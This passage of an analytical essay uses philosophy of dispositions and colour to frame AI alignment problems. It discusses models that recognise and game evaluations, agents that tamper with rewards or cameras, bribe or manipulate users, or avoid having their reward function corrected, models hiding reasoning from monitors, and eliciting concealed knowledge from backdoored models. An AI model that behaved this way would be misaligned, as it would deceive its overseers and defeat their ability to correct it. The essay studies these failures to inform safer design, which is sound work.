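Lewis's condition excludes the robot with the drawer. The designer can require that the plate already has some property that would lead the watcher to press if the plate kept that property while the watcher looked. An empty plate has no such property. As with the glass, the designer must not hold too much fixed. A watcher might check the fruit by cutting it open, and a rule that nothing on the plate may change would prevent that good inspection.

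A jammed button resembles Friend's fishing line, because it would send its signal whether or not a watcher looked at the plate. Friend's second condition suggests a useful check, that the report depends on the fruit. The watcher should press the button if the apricot is there and not press it otherwise. A frightened watcher fails this check because they would press either way, but a watcher fooled by a wax apricot passes it because they would stop pressing if somebody removed the wax.

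Masks cause the opposite mistake. If a lid covers a real apricot, a watcher would not press the button, and the system would get no credit for the fruit. The designer can add "with no lid" to the suitable conditions, then "with the lights on", then "with no photograph in the way", and so on. A general clause excluding all finks, masks and mimics would be shorter, but a training program can't apply it until somebody has worked out what counts as each.

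In an example of a mimic, the plate is empty, but the robot greets every visitor with a convincing story about the apricot it has just washed and put in the refrigerator, and the visitor presses the button out of kindness. Lewis would require that the press come about in a direct and standard way, through the visitor seeing an apricot on the plate. Johnston added a similar requirement to his account of colour to deal with the spinning disc. The case of HIV shows that the designer has to choose whether to include this requirement, because the word "would" does not settle it.

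### Inspections that change the inspector

Sometimes an encounter changes the perceiver but not the object. Lewis imagines a disc disposed to give him a sensation of yellow. Suppose that coming near the disc would change him so that he did not have the sensation. His disposition to respond to the disc is then finkish, but the disc's disposition to affect him is not. Lewis describes the disc's disposition as one to affect him as he would be if he had not changed. Because he always changes, the disc never gives him the sensation.

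Saul Kripke's more drastic example is killer yellow, an imaginary shade that, because of a quirk in human nerves, instantly kills anyone who sees it. Nobody would experience yellow from it, which seems to refute the view that yellow things are those disposed to look yellow. Lewis thinks the view survives this example, though it may have other faults. A killer-yellow object is still disposed to look yellow to viewers who keep their ordinary responses, although no viewer would keep them.

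Something similar could happen in an ordinary inspection. Suppose a system has to keep a storeroom in a state where no inspector who entered would report a fault. If the room filled with carbon monoxide, an inspector would collapse before reporting anything, and the system would meet its objective. In a less violent case, a screen by an office door shows each visitor a film so persuasive that they afterwards call any room clean. Every inspector would then approve the office, even if it were dirty.

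Lewis's treatment of the disc suggests a remedy. The designer can ask what the inspector would report if the visit did not change how they respond to evidence. An inspector who stayed conscious would report the gas, and one who kept their old standards would report the dirt. The designer should hold fixed only the inspector's way of judging, because an inspector whose beliefs could not change would learn nothing about the room to report. But a change in belief is hard to separate from a change in judgment when what the inspector learns gives them good reason to judge differently.

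### Models that suspect a test

The thing inspected may also be an AI model. Evaluators test a model to find out how it tends to behave in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the results could mislead them if the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass any test it recognised, like a robot that brings out the apricot when it hears footsteps.

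Many models now consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when the company told them a monitoring program was watching.

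A model may think about tests without behaving differently in them. One direct way to check is to vary whether the model believes it is in a test, as peralice (2026) did with two Anthropic models in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

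| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took the shortcut with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An announced test would have greatly underestimated how often the newer model cheated when nobody mentioned a test. This result comes from a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. In another task, which had flaws the model could exploit, Fable 5.2 cheated without any such prompting. Its good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising tests that contain an obvious trap.

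A test can hide a model's good dispositions as well as its bad ones. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

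Anthropic's figures leave it unclear whether awareness of being tested makes a model's choices better or worse. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and they score each test transcript on whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

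Whether test awareness masks a disposition or makes it finkish depends on what has the disposition. A model's weights stay the same during a test, so the copy under test and a copy at work have the same make-up. If dispositions depend only on make-up, both copies are disposed to cheat, and recognising the test masks that disposition in the copy under test. If the disposition instead belongs to the running agent, including everything it has just read, then the opening sentence changes the agent, and its disposition to cheat is finkish. Choi and Gundersen's approach may be more practical. Evaluators can record how the model is disposed to behave with and without the sentence, then ask which situation real use resembles.

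If recognition works like packing, evaluators might try to remove it. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that removing awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. These methods require evaluators to have access to the model's internals and to find the right feature there. A real model may not be as simple as one trained to have a single known trigger.

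Making tests more realistic will probably not solve the whole problem. The AISI case study notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic its details were. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six openly available models it examined represented evaluation and deployment differently in at least some layers. This difference may or may not affect their behaviour.

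Evaluators may also want to know why a model behaves differently when tested. It might have learned in training to respond to accidental features of tests, or it might pursue different aims when it thinks nobody is checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can tell which explanation is right by looking only at behaviour within the evaluation. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model because the model so often appeared to recognise the tests. This seems sensible when a test may be changing what it is supposed to measure, but it leaves the developer without an answer.

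### If everyone's colour vision changed

Even when an inspection changes nothing, the designer has to say which observers are suitable. Suppose everyone's eyes changed overnight so that grass looked red to them, as yellow things do in Averill's argument, though the grass itself was physically the same. On the flexible reading of the dispositionalist's definition, the relevant perceivers are those who are normal in the situation being described, so the grass is no longer green, whereas on the rigidified reading they are normal perceivers as they actually are, so it stays green.

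López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, treats colour as a rigidified property and being funny as a flexible one. To tell which kind a property is, he imagines that observers have changed and asks whether the word still seems to apply. For instance, *The Simpsons* is funny, but it would amuse nobody in a world where the programme was the same and people's sense of humour had changed completely. If it seems wrong to call the programme funny in that world, then being funny depends on the audience there and is flexible. López de Sa reports that most people's intuitions agree with this, though he accepts that someone could coherently insist that the programme was still funny and that its audience was unlucky.

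The choice between these readings matters in practice when an AI system can change its observers. Suppose a hotel asks for a wall that normal viewers would see as green.

| What happens | Flexible objective | Rigidified objective |
|---|---|---|
| The system paints the wall green | Met | Met |
| The system alters everyone's vision so that the white wall looks green | Met | Not met |
| The system paints the wall green, and a disease then makes green paint look grey to everyone | Not met | Met |

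The second row is a reason to rigidify. A system powerful enough to alter everybody's eyes could satisfy the flexible objective while leaving the wall white. Similarly, a system asked to write jokes that people would find funny could lower people's standards instead of improving its jokes. The third row shows a drawback of rigidifying. The wall would still count as green, but none of the hotel's guests would enjoy it, and the system would have no reason to repaint it.

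The two readings agree whenever the observers have not changed, so a system cannot use ratings collected before any change to learn which reading the designer meant.

The phrase "as they actually are" also doesn't specify a time. Philosophers use it to contrast the actual world with merely possible ones, so this matters less to them than to a designer. If a system persuades its raters next month, the persuaded raters will then be the raters as they actually are. The designer therefore has to specify a time, for example by tying the objective to the raters as they are on the day training begins.

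### Agents that judge by their present reward function

Everitt and colleagues study several designs that fix the observer in different ways. For a program that computes rewards, the observer's standards are the reward function Θ^R, which may change over time. At step k, a standard reward maximiser tries to increase the first of these sums, and an agent with current-reward-function optimisation tries to increase the second:

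$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^{R}_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^{R}_k)$$

The only difference is the last subscript. The first sum scores each future state with the reward function in force at that step, so the agent can gain by changing the function. The second scores every future state with the current reward function. An agent that maximizes the second sum also uses its current reward function to evaluate any change to that function, so it usually has no reason to switch to one that gives high rewards more easily. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

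But "now" refers to a different time at each step, so if the reward function changes between steps, the agent starts to pursue different things. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then pull them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the design by whether the agent accounts for such changes when it plans.

Their gridworld of rocks and diamonds shows how the two versions differ. It contains two rocks and one diamond, and the weights wrongly reward rocks until a visit to the user corrects them. An agent that takes future changes into account can predict that if it keeps its present weights, it will end up with two rocks in the goal area, worth 2 points per step by those weights. If it visits the user, its later self will put the diamond there instead, which is worth −1 by the present weights. The agent therefore walks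 around the user and collects rocks. It does not tamper with the weights to get easy rewards, but it avoids having them corrected.

The other version plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present weights, even if those weights change. This assumption is false, but because of it the agent expects a visit to the user to make no difference to what it does afterwards, and so has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. The user is on its route, and it doesn't take a detour, so the user corrects the weights. The agent then collects the diamond as the designers intended.

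The first version protects a good reward function against accidents, while the second lets users correct a bad one, so neither is better for every purpose. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm may affect which version a designer gets. Some forms of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally take changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will come next, may naturally ignore them.

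The proofs for both versions assume that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The first version's proof also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Privacy can fail even when the agent is a program, because people may be able to inspect its reward function. The agent may then have reason to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate.

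Privacy is much less plausible when the observer is a person. An owner whom a household robot has persuaded may give it different rewards, but may also leave doors unlocked, buy the robot better tools or tell friends to get one. Holding the standard of judgement fixed removes only the incentive to change the observer to get a better verdict. A robot that judged everything by its owner's original standards could still have reasons to influence the owner, because it could use these other effects.

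### Agents that learn the observer's standards

A second family of designs treats the user's corrections as information. Everitt and colleagues adopt the term "uninfluenceable" from a 2020 paper by Stuart Armstrong and others. A process for learning a reward function is uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. The agent can still learn which reward function is right, but it can't expect to steer the process towards one that is easier to satisfy.

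Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds or rocks, and believes that the user answers questions correctly 90% of the time. If it asks, its confidence that the user wants diamonds will go to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The average is 50%, the same as before it asked. Now suppose that rocks are easier to collect and that the agent could bribe the user to answer "rocks". If it understands that a bribed answer tells it nothing about what the user wants, its confidence will stay at 50% and it will gain nothing from the bribe.

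The protection fails if the agent predicts that bribes work but still treats a bribed answer as 90% reliable. It can then foresee that a bribe will reduce its confidence in diamonds to 10%, so it has a reason to offer one. An agent that misunderstands bribes completely would not have this motive, because it would expect an honest answer with or without a bribe. But it would still learn the wrong objective if somebody else bribed the user.

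Everitt and colleagues call one design of this sort direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends, and it treats everything the user does as evidence about that function. In the gridworld, if the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It would ignore an unreliable source of instructions if the gridworld also contained one.

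The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how well the user's behaviour reveals it. The designer has to assume how the two are related. One proposal is to assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but a user whom the agent has threatened or misled may not. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

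The other design, the counterfactual reward function, is closer to the idea of a suitable observer. The designer chooses a safe policy that should have very little influence on the user. Whatever the agent has actually done, it maximises the reward function that the user would have installed if it had followed that policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user changes the weights can work out that the user would have chosen to reward diamonds in that case. It collects diamonds without needing to visit the user.

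Here the suitable conditions are those the safe policy would have produced, so the designer doesn't have to list every bribe, threat and flattering remark. The design resembles the "natural shifts" objective that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. The agent also doesn't have to assume anything about how rational the user is, as long as it can learn what causes the user to update the weights and these causes work the same way under both policies.

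| Design | Whose standards count | What it does in the gridworld | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | The reward function in force at each step | Changes the weights and collects both rocks and diamonds | Gains by tampering |
| Current reward function, taking changes into account | The reward function in force now | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects mistakes from correction |
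| Current reward function, ignoring changes | The reward function in force now | Passes the user and collects diamonds | Does not prepare for corrections |
| Direct learning | The user's real intentions | Seeks out the user, then collects diamonds | Needs a correct account of how behaviour reveals intentions |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function that a safe policy would have led to | Collects diamonds | Has to predict events that never happen |

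Agents with learning designs can plan for several possible corrections at once, which may make them more careful about side effects in the meantime. Their remaining incentive is to get more information. This is usually welcome, but an agent might forcibly interrogate a user to find out what the user wants. Armstrong's condition does not rule this out, because it concerns which answer the agent expects, not how it speeds up the learning.

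### Old mistakes and imagined observers

An objective based on how an observer would judge on a date the designer chooses also preserves that observer's mistakes. If the observer cannot tell wax fruit from real fruit on that date, the system will keep treating wax as fruit, even if the observer later learns to spot fakes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs remove incentives to tamper with a reward function but leave open how to specify a good one.

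A hypothetical observer can be better informed than any real one, but nobody can collect their reports. To learn what an expert would say about an answer after a week of checking it, a designer has to pay an expert for that week or train a model to predict the verdict. The model's prediction is itself a report, and a system rewarded for it can look for answers that the model overrates. The designer could pay for the full check on a random sample of answers to measure how often the predictions are wrong within that sample, but a capable system might learn which kinds of answer the sample tends to miss.

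A counterfactual user may also know too little. Suppose a cleaning robot tries a new solvent, which damages the floor, and the user responds by adding a penalty for damage. Under the safe policy, the robot would never have used the solvent, and the user would never have thought of the penalty. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may therefore ignore a real correction. The rule that protects the agent's objective from manipulation also prevents the user from correcting it in response to what the agent has done.

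Their suggested compromise combines two of the designs. The agent learns its objective by an uninfluenceable process, but it plans as if that process will never change, so it has no reason to stop anyone from changing it. If the robot ignored the penalty for damaged floors, the user could replace the whole learning process with one that accepts whatever reward function the user installs. The user would have to notice the damage to do this in time.

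## Pointing the objective at the world behind the report

If a system's objective is defined by what an observer would report, the observer's mistakes become part of the objective. A designer could instead make the state of the world the objective and have the system treat reports only as evidence about it. If an observer pressed a button to report an apricot on a plate, the system would treat the press as evidence that the apricot was there, and would stop relying on the button once it learned that somebody had jammed it. It is difficult to get a system to aim at the apricot itself when training can supply only reports.

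### The property that causes the look

Physicalists about colour also treat how a thing looks as evidence of its colour, not as the colour itself. They hold that red is the physical property that normally causes things to look red.

The main difficulty for this view is metamers, which are physically different lights or surfaces that look exactly alike. They exist because the eye discards most of the information in the light that reaches it. A person with normal colour vision has three types of cone, the receptors for colour, and each type adds up the light it receives into a single number:

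$$c_i = \int E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,s_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

Here E(λ) is the strength of the illumination at wavelength λ, ρ(λ) is the fraction the surface reflects, and s_i(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type i. Many different surfaces produce the same three numbers and so look the same. Changing the lamp changes E, so two surfaces that matched in the shop may not match at home.

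*Color Physicalism* (2002), a set of lecture notes, points out that the lights that count as red have little in common except their similar effects on certain kinds of eyes. A physicalist who wants to say which lights count as red therefore has to mention perceivers again.

An objective can have the same problem. Suppose the designer defines the goal as whatever normally causes the watcher to press. If the causes were as varied as the causes of looking red, they would share only their effect on the watcher, and the objective would be report-based after all. Apricots are easier than colours because they have plenty in common besides how they look. They grow on one kind of tree, contain a stone and go off within days. Other goals are more like red. Polite replies, for instance, may share little except the impression they make on people.

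### Which cause?

Even if a real apricot preceded every press, it was not the only cause of the press. The fruit reflected light, the light formed an image in the watcher's eye, and the image led to a belief. In ordinary cases all of these occur together, so the selection problem is how to pick out the apricot as the goal, rather than the light or the image.

The notes describe the philosopher David Armstrong's theory of colour, which identifies the colour a thing looks to have with a cause nearer the eye, the light the thing is giving off at the time. Armstrong thought it arbitrary to treat one kind of illumination as revealing a thing's true colour. On his view, a white object under a hidden red lamp really turns red. He allowed a second sense of "red", for things that would give off such light under normal illumination, so people can call a tomato red in the dark. In the first sense, a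 green lamp would be enough to make a white wall green.

Armstrong also explained why a colour word refers to one physical property and not another. People know that redness is visible, that ripe tomatoes and stop signs have it, that it resembles orange, and that nothing can be red and green all over. The word "red" refers to the property that fits this whole description, and other colour words work the same way. A designer could likewise describe an apricot as something that has a certain look, has weight, rolls when pushed, tastes sweet and stays on the plate when the lights go out. Neither the light from the fruit nor an image of it fits this description. A wax apricot fits part of it, so the description needs enough detail to exclude wax.

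Philosophers of mind ask a similar question about perception. When a frog sees a fly, both the fly and a pattern on the frog's retina cause its brain state, so why does that state represent the fly and not the pattern? In the 1980s, Fred Dretske pointed out that one fly produces many different retinal patterns, depending on its distance and angle, so the brain state correlates with the fly but not with any single pattern. A critic can reply that the state represents the whole list of patterns. Dretske answered that an animal that learns can keep adding new cues to the list, so only the distant object stays the same. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, appeal to purpose. Frogs have this mechanism because it helped their ancestors catch food, so the state represents the food rather than the retinal pattern.

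Both answers help a designer, but neither solves the selection problem for a system in training. If the system receives reports through several cameras, a scale and a second watcher, no single image accompanies all of them, which favours the fruit over the image as the objective. But "whatever makes people approve" also stays the same across all these routes. The appeal to purpose is right about what the designer meant, but a system built for one purpose can still pursue something else.

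### A toy problem with a hidden apricot

On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discusses a test for learning systems based on the selection problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The system receives a complicated percept S, which serves as its camera, and a simple reward R.

At first the designer restricts the system's actions, for example to numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within this range the system can affect only some of the hidden variables. The others stay at zero, so the reward equals E₁. When the designer lifts the restriction, the system can change those variables too. Some of their settings produce reward without an apricot, and do so more easily than the system could by producing one.

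In the simplest case there is one extra variable, E₂, which is 1 when the system's arm is on the button, and

$$R = \max(E_1, E_2)$$

E₂ is 0 throughout the restricted phase, so a system that pursues apricots and one that pursues reward receive the same reward. Suppose that afterwards attempts to supply an apricot succeed 60% of the time and attempts to reach the button succeed 95% of the time. A system that pursues reward will then switch to the button. Arbital predicts that current training methods would produce this result, though it describes the experiment as untested.

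A solution must produce a system that uses its new abilities to supply apricots more effectively, so the designer can't simply switch off learning after the restricted phase. The designer also can't give the system a percept that matches E₁ whatever the system does, because the system might then have learned only to pursue that percept. In a realistic version, the system could put a television screen in front of any of its sensors.

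Arbital describes two approaches. In the first, while the system is passive and cannot interfere with the signals, it would use statistical methods to infer which hidden variable explains the rewards, and would then pursue that variable. In the second, the system would learn to avoid tampering. The designer would repeatedly widen its options, each time opening an easy route to reward without apricots. An extra signal, Q, would at first mark which rewards were fake. The designer would later switch Q off to see whether the system had learned to avoid tampering in general.

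Yudkowsky thinks researchers are closer to being able to try teaching a system to avoid tampering, but he has more hope for identifying causes. If a stranger started interfering with the button, a system that had identified apricots as its goal would probably keep supplying them, while one that had only learned not to interfere with the button might stop. Teaching a system to avoid tampering also requires people to recognise every fake while Q is on. If they miss some, the system may learn to avoid only the kinds they noticed.

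### Objectives that use the whole history

Several designs assume that the designer can write down the right goal and needs a way to attach it to the agent. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximiser. This agent has a utility function U as part of itself and applies it directly to the histories h that it expects, instead of trying to increase the numbers that a reward device sends. A history is everything the agent has done and observed. No reward device appears in the agent's calculation, so it gains nothing by changing one.

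If the designer is unsure of the right utility function, the agent can consider many candidates and learn which is correct. Dewey called this a value learner. It gives each history the value

$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

which averages the candidates, weighted by how probable the history makes them. Such an agent judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, which seems to invite it to acquire an easy one. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this does not permit ordinary wireheading. The rule P(U | h) is part of the agent's definition and determines which events count as evidence, so physically rewriting some component does not count unless the rule counts it. The designer still has to choose a good rule. If praise counts as evidence for whatever the agent finds easy, the agent can gain by extracting praise.

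None of this prevents self-deception if U depends only on what the agent observes. An agent that wants to see an apricot can show itself a picture of one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a history also contains the agent's own actions, so a reward function based on the whole history can give no reward for an apricot that appeared because the agent taped a picture to its lens. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy with no random choices reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the function could reward the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping.

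As Everitt and colleagues say, a designer who could write that function could program the behaviour directly. A useful reward function has to identify success however the agent achieves it, which is much harder when the agent can influence its own observations. A history-based function also doesn't prevent the agent from replacing it, since the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has installed a new one. The designer would also need a design that keeps the reward function fixed.

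### Objectives that use a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from how people value things they cannot currently see. His dogs are out of sight while he writes, but based on his mental model, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

His agent works in two steps. It first learns the most probable model, q, of the environment that produced its history. It then computes utility from the hidden states z of that model:

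$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard's main example has three switches, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it scores 1 at each step if its action matches r. Since r always copies the previous value of s, an agent that keeps watching can work out r exactly. The agent can also replace its view of s and v with any values it likes, which gives it a delusion box.

The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at every step. If the agent stops watching, it still knows r for one step. By Hibbard's rules, its best guess is then right 99% of the time for two steps, about 98% of the time at the step after that, and no more often than chance in the long run. Using the delusion box would therefore lower the agent's utility, so the agent doesn't use it.

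Hibbard presents this as an example, not a general proof. The designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the description must match exactly one thing in whatever model the agent learns. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed", which would fail if there were no such variable or more than one. The world must also stay somewhat unpredictable, because an agent with a perfect model of a world without chance has no further need to observe. For goals such as an apricot or a clean office, the greatest obstacle is finding the right match. *Universal agents and utility functions* says it is strictly harder to recognise and describe the patterns people value than to specify rewards.

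Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards, which are computed from the agent's belief state, a summary of what the agent has learned from its history. The reward function has to interpret this summary correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and a later model as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function designed for the old format would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers such changes when planning may try to preserve its current model, which would stop it from learning a better one. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no such incentive.

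The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't push it to track the diamonds unless they sometimes affect what it will see. In the gridworld they do, because the agent can clear the fakes from its view and see the real diamonds again. This method can't reward success if nothing the agent could observe would reveal whether it had done the task.

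### Easy and hard wireheading

Dewey's design removes a system's incentive to tamper with its reward device. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, calls this incentive the easy problem of wireheading.

The hard problem arises when the right standard is in people's heads and nobody can build it into the system. A system that tries to satisfy a person has an incentive to make that person easier to satisfy. A single design change solved the easy problem, but nobody has found one like it for the hard problem.

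Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* extends this to goals in the environment. It considers a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the system learns to classify what it observes, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Its designers could add such videos as negative examples, but they would have to anticipate every trick.

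The designers could instead have the system first learn a physical model of what happened in each example, and then learn which states of the model count as building a bridge. It should then reject a new kind of video because no bridge is involved. If its physical model improves, it can relearn the classification from the same examples.

But people supplied the labels, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit them at least as well as the intended one, and better if anyone made a mistake. No further example can exclude this hypothesis, because the example would need a label different from the one people gave it. Demski suggests asking people about invented cases, such as a world that contains a bridge but nobody to label it. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand,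 which is itself a difficult problem.

One critic, whose view resembles Turner's, thinks this approach asks for too much, because skilful training on human feedback can give a system good values without anyone specifying them exactly. The reply is that no feedback counts against a system that aims at the feedback process itself. Both points can be true, because when feedback cannot separate two goals, which one the system learns depends on what the learning method favours. That method could favour the other goal over the labelling hypothesis, which is more complicated. But the o3 checkpoints sided with their grader more strongly as training went on, which is some evidence that designers should not count on that outcome.

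### The pointers problem

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is unclear what it would even mean to give a system the right goal. He imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country. He ranks a world low if he notices mass graves in a news photograph, but the pictures usually show no sign of the genocide, so the system infers that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

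This goes wrong because the system learned from Wentworth's estimate of how good each world was. He wants people to be happy, including people he will never meet, not merely to look happy to him. Asking him to rank the system's actions instead would help only if he could predict their results, and he may lack the concepts to do so, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering.

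The obvious remedy is to pursue what he values instead of his estimate of it. This is difficult when the thing someone values doesn't exist. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. In Wentworth's model, a person tries to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X stands for hidden variables in that person's picture of the world, such as trees, other people's feelings and perhaps ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in an AI system's model of it, correspond to X, and to define "correspond".

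Wentworth thinks that at least some of these variables do have counterparts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with very different concepts could recognise the pattern. "Apricot" should be at least as easy. "A clean office" or "a fair summary" might be harder, because they depend more on what people care about.

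Even if large language models already have most human concepts and plainly understand the word "apricot", as an optimist could argue, a designer still has to find the concept's counterpart inside the system and connect the objective to it. Such understanding makes it more likely that a counterpart exists, but it isn't enough to motivate the system, just as an alien might understand human happiness perfectly and not care about it.

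### Asking a model what it knows

If the system's model already represents whether there is an apricot, a designer might ask the system whether there is one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many locks and traps to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like.

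Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense account for the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train the reporter to answer honestly.

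People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, but at least two kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

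| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and people can tell | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber has obviously taken it | "No" | "No" |
| A robber has taken it, but the video looks normal | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can include only the first two rows, where the answers are identical. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator copies those mistakes and scores higher. A system that chose plans based on a human simulator's answers would again have an incentive to fool the camera.

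*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with causal influence diagrams. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most probable. A system that is capable enough and has enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which suggests training for honesty by rewarding correct answers. The paper also proves two negative results. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system will give the answers the evaluator would approve and will not be honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives approved answers instead of honest ones.

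The first result depends heavily on defining a robustly capable system as one that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions, because such a system must copy every mistake that increases its reward. The second result shows only that training may go wrong, not that it probably will. It also assumes that the training method does not favour some equally capable systems over others. That assumption could fail for a method that examined a model's internals or favoured simpler ways of answering.

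Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal of this kind, which rewards a reporter for responding to differences between worlds that look identical on camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so it doesn't earn the reward. But a reporter could earn it by responding to a hidden fact unrelated to the diamond. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, then asks it to answer for an ideal one. This may draw out knowledge that no real evaluator has, but it depends on what the model takes an ideal evaluator to be, which is hard to check.

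### Results from 2025 and 2026

Experiments have mostly tested a simpler problem, in which a model does not reveal something that both it and the researchers know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny having it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective method was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

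In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) borrowed a method from criminal investigation. Examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and measured which option their activations marked as correct, regardless of which answer the models gave.

| Condition | How often the method found the right answer |
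|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| A model trained to answer wrongly unless it saw a trigger | 0.85 |
| A model trained to imitate a weaker one | 0.63 |
| The eight models on questions they did not know | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Guessing | 0.25 |

After researchers trained the knowledge out of a model, the result fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the model had never known. The method can therefore help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Dingeto also found that the models used this signal. Adding it to a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same kind. But a model trained to evade the method can defeat it.

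*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reviews the model's behaviour. Anthropic had trained one model to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to hide this, and the persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. Some of this success may come from shortcuts in the persona's training data. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports a harder test, using a model that withholds what it knows about flaws in code. Every elicitation method the researchers tried failed, although the model's written reasoning contained signs of the withheld answers.

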